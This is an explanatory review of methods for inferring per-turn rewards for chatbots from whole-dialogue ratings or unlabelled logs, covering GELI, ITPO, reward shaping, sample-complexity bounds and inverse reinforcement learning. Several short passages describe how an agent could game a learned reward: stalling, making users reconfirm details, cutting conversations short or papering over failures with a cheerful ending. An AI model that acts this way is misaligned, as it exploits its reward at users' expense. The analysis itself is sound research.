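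Human raters found less difference between the old and new methods. The table shows their judgements of replies to CANDOR conversations, again as percentages.

| Criterion | Untrained Llama 2 | GELI | LLM-GELI, transcript only | LLM-GELI with listener's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 20.7 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Positivity | 22.0 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Social understanding | 23.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
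| Want to keep talking | 19.0 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| Interesting | 8.7 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| Reuse | 16.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Specific | 86.3 | 84.7 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Makes sense | 94.3 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Fluent | 92.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.3 |

GELI scored higher than the transcript-only version of LLM-GELI on five of the first six rows, which concern how appealing a reply is, and higher than the version with behaviour on four. Most of these gaps are within the variation between batches. Both versions of LLM-GELI beat GELI by 5 to 9 points on the last three rows, where GELI had fallen below the untrained model. LLM-GELI mostly avoided that loss. Its main advantages are therefore that nobody has to write a rule for interpreting faces and that the chatbot stays coherent.

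Results on other conversations were mixed. With SODA histories, the transcript-only version scored below the untrained model on four of the six measures of appeal. With histories from emotional-support conversations, the version with behaviour raised positivity from 17% to 36% and reuse from 17% to 40%, ahead of GELI on both. However, the share of its replies that made sense fell from 92% to 77%.

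The percentages are also hard to compare between the two papers. For SODA histories, raters gave the untrained Llama 2 a positivity of 70% in the 2024 study and 3% in the 2025 study, although the question is worded the same in both papers. On CANDOR, GELI's lead over the untrained model in positivity shrank from 18 points to 4. The chatbots' ranking changed less than the gaps between them, and the rating-only chatbot had the lowest reuse score in both studies.

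### Training data from people, tests on single replies

In both studies, Lee and colleagues trained each reward network and each chatbot only once because of limited computing power. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated from another random starting point. The papers' margins of error measure variation between batches of replies from the same trained chatbot, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ.

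The logs contain people talking to people, so they cover a chatbot's replies poorly. A listener who smiles at a friend's story about a bad flatmate may react differently when the same story comes from a chatbot, which has never had a flatmate. A company with video calls between customers and its own agent could avoid this problem. A company with only text chats has no faces to analyze, so it would need reactions that appear in the text.

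Raters judged single replies, whereas the survey question was about a whole conversation, and the two judgments can differ widely. The participants had mostly enjoyed their conversations, yet raters ticked the human replies less often than the untrained Llama 2's on six of the eight criteria in 2024. "Uh huh. Yeah." keeps a spoken conversation going but looks dull beside a full paragraph of sympathy, even though half an hour of such paragraphs could be exhausting. Neither study had people hold full conversations with the retrained chatbots and then answer the survey question, which would have tested the objective directly.

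### Implicit turn-wise policy optimisation

Reward networks trained once on old logs become less reliable as the chatbot changes. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, a method that keeps updating the reward while the chatbot learns. ITPO needs an outcome between 0 and 1 for each new dialogue but no signal from individual turns.

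ITPO uses two copies of the agent's language model. One copy, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns from the outcomes. The reward for a turn compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the reply:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets the scale of the rewards. If the learning copy is three times as likely as the reference to produce a reply, the reward is $1.10\beta$. If it is half as likely, the reward is $-0.69\beta$.

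The sum of the turn rewards, passed through a function $\sigma$ that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, has to predict the outcome:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[R \log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big) + (1 - R)\log\Big(1 - \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big)\right]$$

This is another form of return decomposition, since only the sum of the rewards has to fit. Replies that tend to appear in successful dialogues become more probable under $\pi_\phi$ and so earn higher rewards. Earlier versions of the technique rewarded each word or word fragment separately. Wang and colleagues found that the same words scored high at one point in training and low at another, while totals for whole turns stabilized quickly.

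The scale of the totals still drifted during training, so a normalised version uses them only to divide up the actual outcome:

$$\tilde r_t = R \cdot \frac{\exp(r_t / \eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(r_j / \eta)}$$

With $\eta = 1$, turn rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A very small $\eta$ gives the whole outcome to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large one divides it equally.

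Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on three tasks with a simulated user: helping with a maths problem that the user only partly described, drafting a document to the user's wishes, and diagnosing a patient. The table gives the final scores for different ways of dividing the outcome among the turns. Scores are out of 100, with a deduction for long output. All the trained agents used the same learning algorithm.

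| How the outcome was divided | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| Full outcome credited to every turn | 21.8 | 35.3 | 61.2 |
| Random shares | 24.0 | 33.5 | 60.8 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 22.6 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| ITPO | 26.1 | 39.1 | 63.5 |
| ITPO, normalised | 29.3 | 39.6 | 66.1 |

Normalised ITPO raised the scores on the three tasks by 34%, 12% and 8% compared with crediting every turn with the full outcome. In maths, the share of correct answers rose only from 29.1% to 32.5%, so more than half of the gain came from shorter output. Dividing the credit at random helped in maths but not in the other two tasks, so most of the benefit depends on which turns get the credit. Asking a language model to choose the shares, much as LLM-GELI does, helped less than ITPO on all three tasks, but the model was fairly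 small and a stronger one might have done better.

Unlike the GELI studies, this study compared the inferred turn rewards with human judgements of individual turns. Three experts agreed on the best and worst turn in each of 32 maths, writing or medical dialogues. ITPO's rewards matched 47 of these 64 choices and the normalised version matched 48, compared with 16 expected by chance. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the dialogues and chose directly, matched 58. The experts judged the quality of replies to a simulated user, so the comparison does not show whether the rewards would match real users' reactions.

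## How much a whole-dialogue label can reveal

GELI and ITPO both estimate turn rewards that add up to the rating. Many sets of rewards can add up to the same rating, and further ratings cannot narrow them down to one, even if every user applies the scale with perfect consistency.

### Reward that one turn gains and the next gives back

Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state of a dialogue. It can be used to change the turn rewards $f_t$ as follows:

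$$f'_t = f_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The state $s_{t+1}$ includes the user's answer to the reply, so the new reward may depend on that answer too. Each turn gains the value of the state it leads to, and the next turn gives the same amount back. Over a whole dialogue, everything cancels except the endpoints, as in El Asri and colleagues' reward shaping:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

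If $\Phi$ is zero at the start and end, the return does not change. This operation is called potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential.

In an invented booking dialogue with three turns and a return of 3, the assistant asks how many nights the user needs, which is slightly annoying, then offers a suitable room and confirms it. The potential is 0 at the start, 2 after the user answers the question, 1 after the user accepts the room, and 0 at the end.

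| | Question | Offer | Confirmation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Added term | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| New reward | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Both sets of rewards fit the rating, but the question is the worst turn in one and the best in the other.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. Someone who knew the exact return of every possible dialogue would know the turn rewards up to a potential that is zero at the start. Only the rewards of turns that can never occur would remain completely undetermined.

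This leaves many ways to divide reward among the turns in a chat log. Almost no conversation history occurs twice, so a potential can move reward between the turns of one conversation without affecting any other. In practice, the assumption that similar replies should get similar rewards limits the choice.

Judgements about parts of dialogues contain more information than whole-dialogue labels. Skalse and colleagues show that people's choices between fragments of any length, down to single turns, would determine the reward of every possible turn. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a known statistical pattern in people's mistakes.

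### Maximising the return or each reward separately

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the company retrains its agent. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policy has the highest average return. Shaping shifts the returns of all dialogues that begin in the same state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

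For example, if an agent earns a bonus of 1 each time the user confirms a detail, it must lose 1 whenever that detail becomes uncertain again. Otherwise, it could earn bonuses indefinitely by getting the dates wrong and having the user confirm them again.

An agent that maximises the reward of each reply separately, like GELI's chatbot, has no such protection. Suppose the booking assistant could also skip the question and offer a room for one night. The user would correct it, and the remaining turns would bring the return to 2. The potential after the correction is 0.

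| | Ask about nights | Guess one night |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward for the first turn | −0.5 | 0 |
| New reward for the first turn | 1.5 | 0 |
| Return under either set of rewards | 3 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the return asks the question under both sets of rewards. One that looks only at the current turn guesses under the original rewards and asks under the new ones.

The per-turn agent will choose correctly if the potential equals the best return still achievable from each state. In the example, that return is 3 at the start, 3.5 after the question and 2 after the correction. The first-turn reward becomes −0.5 + 3.5 − 3 = 0 for asking and 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 for guessing, because the later benefit of the question now counts towards the turn in which the agent asks it.

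Such a reward, called an advantage, measures how much better or worse a reply is than what a reference agent would achieve on average from the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that maximising the sum of advantages leads to the best policy whichever reference agent is used. But a per-turn agent is guaranteed to make the best choices only if the reference agent is already optimal.

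Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each turn with the expected return from that point on can be a mistake, because summing those returns counts late rewards several times. A dialogue with turn rewards of 3 and 0 would score 3 + 0 = 3, while a worse one with rewards of 0 and 2 would score 2 + 2 = 4.

The split can affect training even for an agent that maximises the return. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that some common learning algorithms make the same updates with shaped rewards as they would with different initial guesses about the value of each reply. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, and a bad one can leave it with a worse policy if training ends early.

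### How many dialogues a sum requires

Real ratings are noisy and logs are finite, so a company also needs to know how much data is enough. Ren and Xie (2026) answer this question in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* for an agent that learns from a fixed log with one label per dialogue. Each turn's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the label equals the sum of these rewards on average.

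Their algorithm, OPAC, estimates two functions together. One is the turn reward $\hat f$, which has to add up to the labels. The other, $q$, predicts the return from each reply onwards. For the current policy $\pi$, OPAC picks the pair that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[q(s_t, \pi) - q(s_t, a_t)\big] + \beta\,(\text{misfit to labels} + \text{inconsistency of } q \text{ with } \hat f).$$

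The first term is the predicted advantage of the current policy over the logged replies. Minimising it makes the algorithm pessimistic, because among functions that fit the log about equally well, it picks one that predicts a low advantage for the current policy. High ratings therefore do little to raise the $q$ of a reply that appears in only a few dialogues. OPAC then makes replies with a high $q$ more probable, and repeats both steps many times.

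Ren and Xie prove that the number of dialogues this requires is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$n \approx \frac{T^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy's average return and $C$ measures coverage. They also construct a problem in which every method needs on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ dialogues, so a cleverer algorithm cannot improve the growth rate in general.

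Coverage here has an exact definition:

$$C = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{\text{probability of reaching } s \text{ and replying } a \text{ at turn } t \text{ under the best policy}}{\text{the same probability under the logged policy}}$$

If the best policy asks about nights at some point in 40% of dialogues and the logged agent asked in 5%, $C$ is at least 8. If the logged agent never asked, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

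The fourth power comes from noise in the label. In the problem that Ren and Xie construct, the agent has two possible replies at each turn, one slightly better than the other, and the logged agent picks at random. The label is either 0 or $T$, so with 20 turns its standard deviation is about 10. If the better reply at one turn adds 0.1 to the return on average, it takes about 40,000 dialogues to estimate the difference in average label between dialogues with and without that reply to a standard error of 0.1.

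With 40 turns, the standard deviation doubles to 20. Each difference to be measured is also half as large, 0.05, because twice as many differences now add up to the same total shortfall. The same calculation then gives 640,000 dialogues, 16 times as many.

This comparison keeps the shortfall fixed in units of total reward, but rating scales usually do not grow with conversation length. If a shortfall of 5% of the maximum return is acceptable at either length, doubling the turns requires only four times the data. The table compares this with labels at every turn, for which Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound that grows as $T^3$.

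| Labels | Growth in dialogues needed | Twice the turns, same total shortfall | Twice the turns, same percentage shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per dialogue | $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 16 times | 4 times |
| One per turn | at least $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 8 times | 2 times |

These formulas describe how the number of dialogues needed grows, but they can't be used to calculate the actual number. For example, with 20 turns and a shortfall of 1, the constants in the proof of the lower bound give a minimum of less than one dialogue.

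The company might instead ask people which of two dialogues they prefer. Ren and Xie find the same dependence on $T$ and $C$, apart from factors that they treat as constants. These factors can be huge, because when one dialogue is so much better that nearly everyone prefers it, the choice reveals almost nothing about how much better it is. Jia and colleagues make this effect explicit in their bound for preferences, which grows exponentially with the range of possible returns.

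### When every turn has to succeed

The picture changes completely if the label is a product instead of a sum. Suppose each turn either succeeds (1) or fails (0), and the dialogue counts as good only if every turn succeeds:

$$R = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_T$$

Ren and Xie prove that any method may then need on the order of $2^T$ dialogues. Their example again has two possible replies at each turn, but now one is right and the other is wrong. Only one of the $2^T$ possible sequences of replies, the one with every reply right, earns a good label. The logged agent picks at random, so its chance of producing that sequence is one in 1,024 for 10 turns and about one in a million for 20. Until that sequence appears in the log, every label is 0, whether the agent got one turn wrong or all of them.

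With 20 turns and 100,000 dialogues, the proof implies that every method falls at least 20 percentage points short of perfect success on average for at least one choice of the right sequence. The difficulty is that the log lacks a dialogue containing all the right replies together, even though each one appears in half of the dialogues and the coverage measure $C$ is only 2. If each turn had its own label, a single dialogue would reveal the right reply at every turn.

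A deployed agent usually gets far more than half its turns right. If it gets each turn right 95% of the time, 36% of its 20-turn dialogues succeed, so the log contains many successes and failures to compare. The exponential result is therefore most worrying for long tasks that the current agent almost never completes.

Treating an all-or-nothing label as a sum creates a different problem. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers a process of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. The average sum is an excellent 99 out of 100, but all 100 steps are correct only 37% of the time. An agent trained on the sum gains little reward for fixing the last 1% of errors.

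### Sums, products and peaks in real ratings

The form of a rating depends on what the user is judging. A rating of effort is probably closest to a sum, since each repeated question takes a little more time. A rating of task success is closer to a product, because a hotel booking with the wrong date fails however good the other turns were. However, users can often correct a mistake before the booking goes through, and a strict product does not account for this.

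A rating may also not depend on anything that happens after a serious failure. Ren and Xie give an example in which rewards count only up to and including the first negative one. Ten turns worth 0.1 each produce a label of 1, and so do two turns worth 1 each followed by a turn worth −1, whatever comes next. Steady progress and a good start that ends in a serious failure can therefore receive the same label.

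Research on memory suggests that a whole-dialogue label may instead reflect mainly the worst turn and the last few turns. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients undergoing colonoscopies and kidney-stone treatment. The patients' later ratings of total pain tracked how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and hardly depended on how long the procedure took.

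This is known as the peak-end pattern. The evidence for it comes from studies of pain rather than conversation, so it is only suggestive for chatbots. The cancelled cab dialogue fits the pattern, because one terrible turn set the rating of the whole dialogue. Amazon's model learned nearly equal weights for the turns, which doesn't fit, though the model may have failed to learn better weights.

If users' ratings follow a peak-end rule, any method that models a rating as the sum of per-turn rewards would get those rewards wrong. Suppose a user's rating is the average of the best turn and the last one. A conversation whose best turn is worth 5 and whose last turn is worth 4 gets 4.5. If the assistant adds another pleasant turn worth 3, the rating drops to 4, so the fitted reward for that turn is −0.5. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to end conversations after a good turn while the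 user still has questions, or to add a cheerful ending to a bad conversation instead of fixing what went wrong in the middle.

In an extreme case, the label contains no information about most turns. Ren and Xie describe a label that equals the highest turn reward, in a setting where the last turn always earns the maximum. Every dialogue then gets the same label, so no amount of data can separate good early turns from bad ones.

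### Why the theoretical results differ in tone

Jia and colleagues are much more optimistic, concluding that learning from whole-dialogue labels is no harder than learning from turn labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of turns. This is consistent with the $T^4$ result, because an extra factor of $T$ is polynomial. Jia and colleagues ignore such factors and ask whether the difficulty has to grow exponentially, while Ren and Xie calculate how large the factor is. Tengyang Xie co-wrote both papers.

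A fitted reward may be too high early in a dialogue and too low later, so that its errors cancel in the logged dialogues but not in the retrained agent's. Jia and colleagues show that this is rare when many different beginnings lead to the same state and many different endings follow it. If the errors before that state varied between beginnings, the same endings could not cancel all of them, and the summed rewards would not match the labels. The error accumulated up to a state must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning. An error that depends only on the state is a potential, which does no harm to an agent that maximises the return.

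This argument works well for a booking system with a few summary states, such as "proposing a date". In a free-text chat, where the state is everything said so far, only one sequence of turns can lead to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single turns is then the same as coverage of whole dialogues. If the best policy is 1.5 times as likely as the logged agent to give each of 20 replies, it is about 3,300 times as likely to produce the whole conversation. The formula is still polynomial in $T$, but $C$ can grow exponentially with $T$. A KL penalty reduces this problem but also rules out larger improvements.

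Emadi is more pessimistic because he studies outcomes that depend only on a process's final state. An early step can affect such an outcome only through its lasting effects, which each later step blurs, whereas the first turn's contribution to a sum stays in the total however long the dialogue continues.

Suppose a user's mood is either good or bad and has a 10% chance of flipping at each turn. A helpful reply raises the chance of a good mood by 50 percentage points. Ten turns later, the difference is about 5 points, and detecting it takes almost 90 times as many dialogues as detecting the original one.

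Emadi calls the share of the signal that survives each step $\eta$. In the mood example it is 0.64. The number of steps before the outcome that $n$ labels can still help to judge is roughly

$$\text{critical horizon} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)},$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how much a good and a bad version of the step differ in their immediate effect. With a million labels, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the horizon is about 110 steps. If $\eta$ is 0.7, it shrinks to 32. More data helps little, since doubling the number of labels adds fewer than seven steps even in the first case.

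Nobody has measured $\eta$ for chat. If it were 0.9, again with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the 500 conversations used to train GELI's reward networks would give a horizon of 37 turns, but the conversations averaged 159 turns. Fading signals could be another reason why training on ratings alone produced such flat rewards.

Emadi writes that the equivalence found by Jia and colleagues does not apply to his setting, because $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps there. His bound is limited to tests that use only the final outcomes, but a dialogue log also contains the messages in between. Walker's method for ELVIS used such intermediate states to work backwards from the final scores. This can help when the messages show how an early reply changed the rest of the conversation.

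A fading signal is also less of a problem for an agent that only maximises the final outcome, because a step whose effects have disappeared no longer affects that outcome. It is more of a problem if the company cares about annoyance that users have forgotten by the time they give a rating.

Emadi proposes checking progress along the way. When every step degrades the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best, and their number must grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. A conversation of 159 turns with a horizon of 37 would require asking the user four times before the end. Participants in a paid study might tolerate this, but Liang and colleagues ruled out such questions in their shop.

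## The Interactive System Optimizer, which infers reward from logs with no ratings

Every method so far has needed some label for each dialogue, even if only a record of success or failure. Many logs contain no labels, but they still show what users chose to do after each reply. The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) infers what users value from these choices. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for search engines, digital assistants and similar products. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) added a second experiment and a list of limitations.

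### The user as the agent

ISO starts by reversing the usual roles, so that the user is the agent and the system is the environment. A state $s$ is now the system's latest response, such as a list of hotels, and an action $a$ is what the user does next, such as picking a hotel or rephrasing the request. The system's behaviour is the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that response $s'$ comes next. Each response gives the user a reward $r(s)$, which the log does not record.

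Li and colleagues assume that users are approximately rational, meaning that they try to collect as much reward as possible but sometimes make mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning can then infer the rewards from users' choices.

Rationality alone does not narrow the answer down enough. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if every reward is zero, all behaviour is optimal, so zero rewards fit any log. Their method adds a rule for how often people take each path $\zeta$ through the states:

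$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\Big(\sum_{s_t \in \zeta} r(s_t)\Big), \qquad r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of the state's features, $\theta$ gives the weight of each feature, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions over paths match how often the features appear in the log. "Maximum entropy" means choosing the most evenly spread of these, so that some paths are favored over others only as much as matching the log requires.

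In an invented log, 1,000 people want a hotel room. Of these, 600 ask for a list and pick from it, 300 describe the room and accept the assistant's suggestion, and 100 ask for a human. The first path must have $\ln(600/300) = 0.69$ more reward than the second and $\ln(600/100) = 1.79$ more than the third. Training starts with all rewards at zero, which predicts about 333 people on each path. It then raises the rewards of states that people visited more often than predicted and lowers the others, until the predictions match the log.

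The method can infer only how the paths differ in total reward. Adding 5 to the total reward of each path would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the method cannot determine from the log whether people enjoyed all three paths or disliked them all.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on satellite-navigation records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For trips left out of training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route gave 72%. People's choices can therefore reveal preferences that a simple rule misses. But the researchers knew where each trip ended, whereas a chat log often does not show what the user was trying to achieve.

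The method recovers the objective of whichever party is treated as the agent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies a related method to conversations between companion chatbots and vulnerable users, with the chatbot as the agent. The resulting rewards describe the objective that the chatbot's replies appear to serve, which may differ from what the users want.

### Making the system the agent again

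Once ISO has estimated the rewards, it looks for the system in which a user who acts optimally would collect the most:

$$T^* = \arg\max_{T}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the user's policy and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

To solve this with ordinary reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues swap the roles and treat the system as the agent. Its state combines its last response with what the user did next, and its action is its next response. The user's estimated policy serves as the environment, and the rewards stay the same. Training therefore makes the system choose the responses that users appear to value.

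Without limits, the system could skip to the most rewarding response, such as confirming a booking before the user has named a hotel. The designers therefore fix which responses may follow each step, and ISO changes only how likely each one is.

The company then deploys the retrained system, and users adapt to it. Their new choices form the next log, and the process repeats until the system and the users' behavior stop changing. Li and colleagues recommend small changes in each round because users find sudden ones hard to follow.

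### Results with 64 states

The first experiment used 40 randomly generated systems, each with 64 states and four user actions. A random quarter of the states had a true reward of 1 and the rest had 0. In each round, ISO received 15,000 paths of 30 to 40 steps from simulated users. The researchers varied how many states could follow each action.

They also varied the quality of the logs. Some contained only optimal behaviour. In others, some paths came from "adversarial" users, who picked the action an optimal user would be least likely to choose. In a third kind, users followed the optimal policy but often failed to choose the best action. For comparison, one set of logs included an exact score for every path, so regression could recover the true rewards perfectly.

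The table shows the value of the system to an optimal user, measured with the true rewards, before and after about 100 rounds.

| Logs | 32 possible next states | 8 possible next states | 2 possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| With exact scores | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| No scores, optimal users | 2.45 | 4.04 | 3.86 |
| No scores, 20% adversarial paths | 2.52 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
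| No scores, 60% adversarial paths | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| No scores, 60% chance of not choosing the best action | 1.96 | 3.83 | 3.72 |

The paper overstates its percentage improvements by reporting the ratio of the final value to the initial one. It lists the rise from 1.50 to 4.21 as an improvement of 281%, but the increase is 181%. Similarly, the "128%" for 60% adversarial paths is an increase of 28%.

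With two possible next states, logs without scores were almost as useful as scored ones. With 32, they produced only about a third of the gain that scored logs did, even when every user behaved optimally. Li and colleagues explain that more connections allow more possible paths, which makes the rewards harder to infer. The problem also gets worse each round because, as the system improves, more users pass through the same few states, and each new log provides less information about the others. A chatbot that can reply with any text has far more than 32 possible next states.

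The results with 60% adversarial paths are surprisingly good, given that most of the behaviour in those logs pointed away from the true rewards. Some of the gain may come simply from making the system predictable. If an action can lead to any of 32 states with similar probability, it leads to a rewarding one about 25% of the time, whatever the user does. If each of the four actions always leads to one fixed state, picked at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one leads to a rewarding state, and an optimal user would choose it. The experiment did not include systems optimised for a random reward, which would show how large this effect is.

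A company would also find 100 rounds hard to arrange, because they would require 1.5 million logged paths and 100 new versions of the system, each followed by time for users to adapt. Most of the improvement came early, though. With scored logs and at most eight next states, it levelled off after about 20 rounds.

### Results with neural networks

In the second experiment, neural networks represented the user, the system and the reward. Each state was a list of 50 numbers, users had ten actions, and each log contained 20,000 paths of up to 40 steps. Li and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network imitates users while another learns to tell the imitation from the real log. The second network supplies the reward, which is higher for steps that resemble real behaviour. A KL penalty kept the retrained system close to the original.

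Three rounds of ISO raised the average return on five random systems when the true reward was simple (the average of the 50 squared numbers). Returns rose even when ISO had to estimate both the reward and the user's policy from logs, which suggests that a company would need real users only to produce the logs. At the two weaker KL penalty settings, returns were lower with the recovered reward than with the true one.

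When the true reward came from a randomly initialised network, the gains were smaller, and in some settings the average return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues expect real products to do better, because real preferences are more regular and companies test their systems before release. That is plausible, but five systems are too few to show how often a round would make a system worse.

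The paper lists several obstacles to using ISO in practice. The method needs many high-quality logs, adversarial training is difficult with complex human behaviour, and the set of possible replies can become extremely large once the system is the agent. Users may also have different goals, which would violate one of the method's main assumptions.

### Users with different goals and limited foresight

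ISO treats the whole log as if one person had produced it. In the invented hotel log, the list path has the highest reward because 600 of the 1,000 people chose it. If the system can reply to any first message with a list, it maximises the recovered reward by always doing so. The 100 people who asked for a human will then get a list too, even if they had good reason to ask. Li and colleagues suggest adding facts about the user to the state so that different users can have different rewards, but they did not test this.

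Assuming near-optimal behaviour can also distort the inferred rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of view. An algorithm that assumes good planning with occasional random mistakes infers that the nearby reward is worth about as much as the distant one. In the study's simulations, using the wrong model of how people plan did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself.

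Something similar can happen when users don't know what a system can do. A user who doesn't know that the hotel assistant can filter rooms by noise will never ask for a quiet one. ISO would then infer that quiet rooms have little value, and the retrained assistant might offer them less often.

### Users who continue because the system failed

Li and colleagues also assume that people continue because they get something out of the interaction, so continued use indicates some satisfaction. But people also continue because they have not yet got what they wanted. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

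Users often persist like this. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. About half contained some friction, and in 79% of those the user tried to put things right. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. A long conversation may therefore reflect an important task or trouble with the assistant as much as enjoyment.

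The user's wording also doesn't always show that a reply has failed. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) note in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* that a user who sees that a reply is incomplete may reword the request without mentioning the failure.

The maximum-entropy formula gives rewards to whole paths, so it can, in principle, allow for a user who may put up with several bad replies for the sake of a good one. Suppose that rephrasing a request gets the right room half the time and a wrong one otherwise, while leaving is worth 0. Rephrasing is worth 2 on average if the right room is worth 5 and a wrong one −1, but also if the right room is worth 1 and a wrong one 3. Under the exponential rule, 88% of users will rephrase in both cases, although the second set of rewards absurdly favours wrong offers.

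Logs from another situation could be used to distinguish the two sets of rewards. If the hotel is full and users know it, 27% would rephrase under the first set, compared with 95% under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that evidence from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. But if users do not know that the hotel is full, they will keep trying, and the log will again appear to show that they like wrong offers.

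DEUS, which Li and colleagues published a year after the longer ISO paper, assumes the opposite, that every turn uses up some of the user's patience. The same log can therefore score differently depending on the assumption about why people stay. If a user rephrases six times before getting a room, the dialogue scores six points more than one that succeeded immediately when each reply adds a point, and six points less when each reply subtracts one.

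Rewards that are always positive can teach an agent to stall, a problem that *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* calls survival bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example in which an agent can reach its goal in two steps, earning 0.30 for the first and 0.48 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.77. Taking the first step, going back for no reward and then taking both steps to the goal gives 1.06. With such rewards, a booking assistant could similarly earn more by asking for the dates twice. Neither ISO simulation modelled a user's decision to leave, so the experiments could not show whether ISO has this problem.

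### Why behaviour cannot reveal both reward and rationality

Better models of planning and more varied logs would reduce these errors, but they cannot remove the need for an assumption about how rational users are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the person's wishes into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. The observed policy is

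$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Three very different explanations therefore fit a user who keeps rephrasing:

| Reward | Planner | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for whatever the user does | Always picks the highest immediate reward | The user enjoys rephrasing |
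| Zero for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | The user rephrases out of habit |
| Negative for whatever the user does | Always picks the lowest immediate reward | The user hates rephrasing and does it anyway |

All three explanations predict the user's behaviour perfectly, so accurate predictions are no evidence that a recovered reward is correct. Observing the user in more situations does not necessarily help either, because each explanation can be extended to cover the new behaviour.

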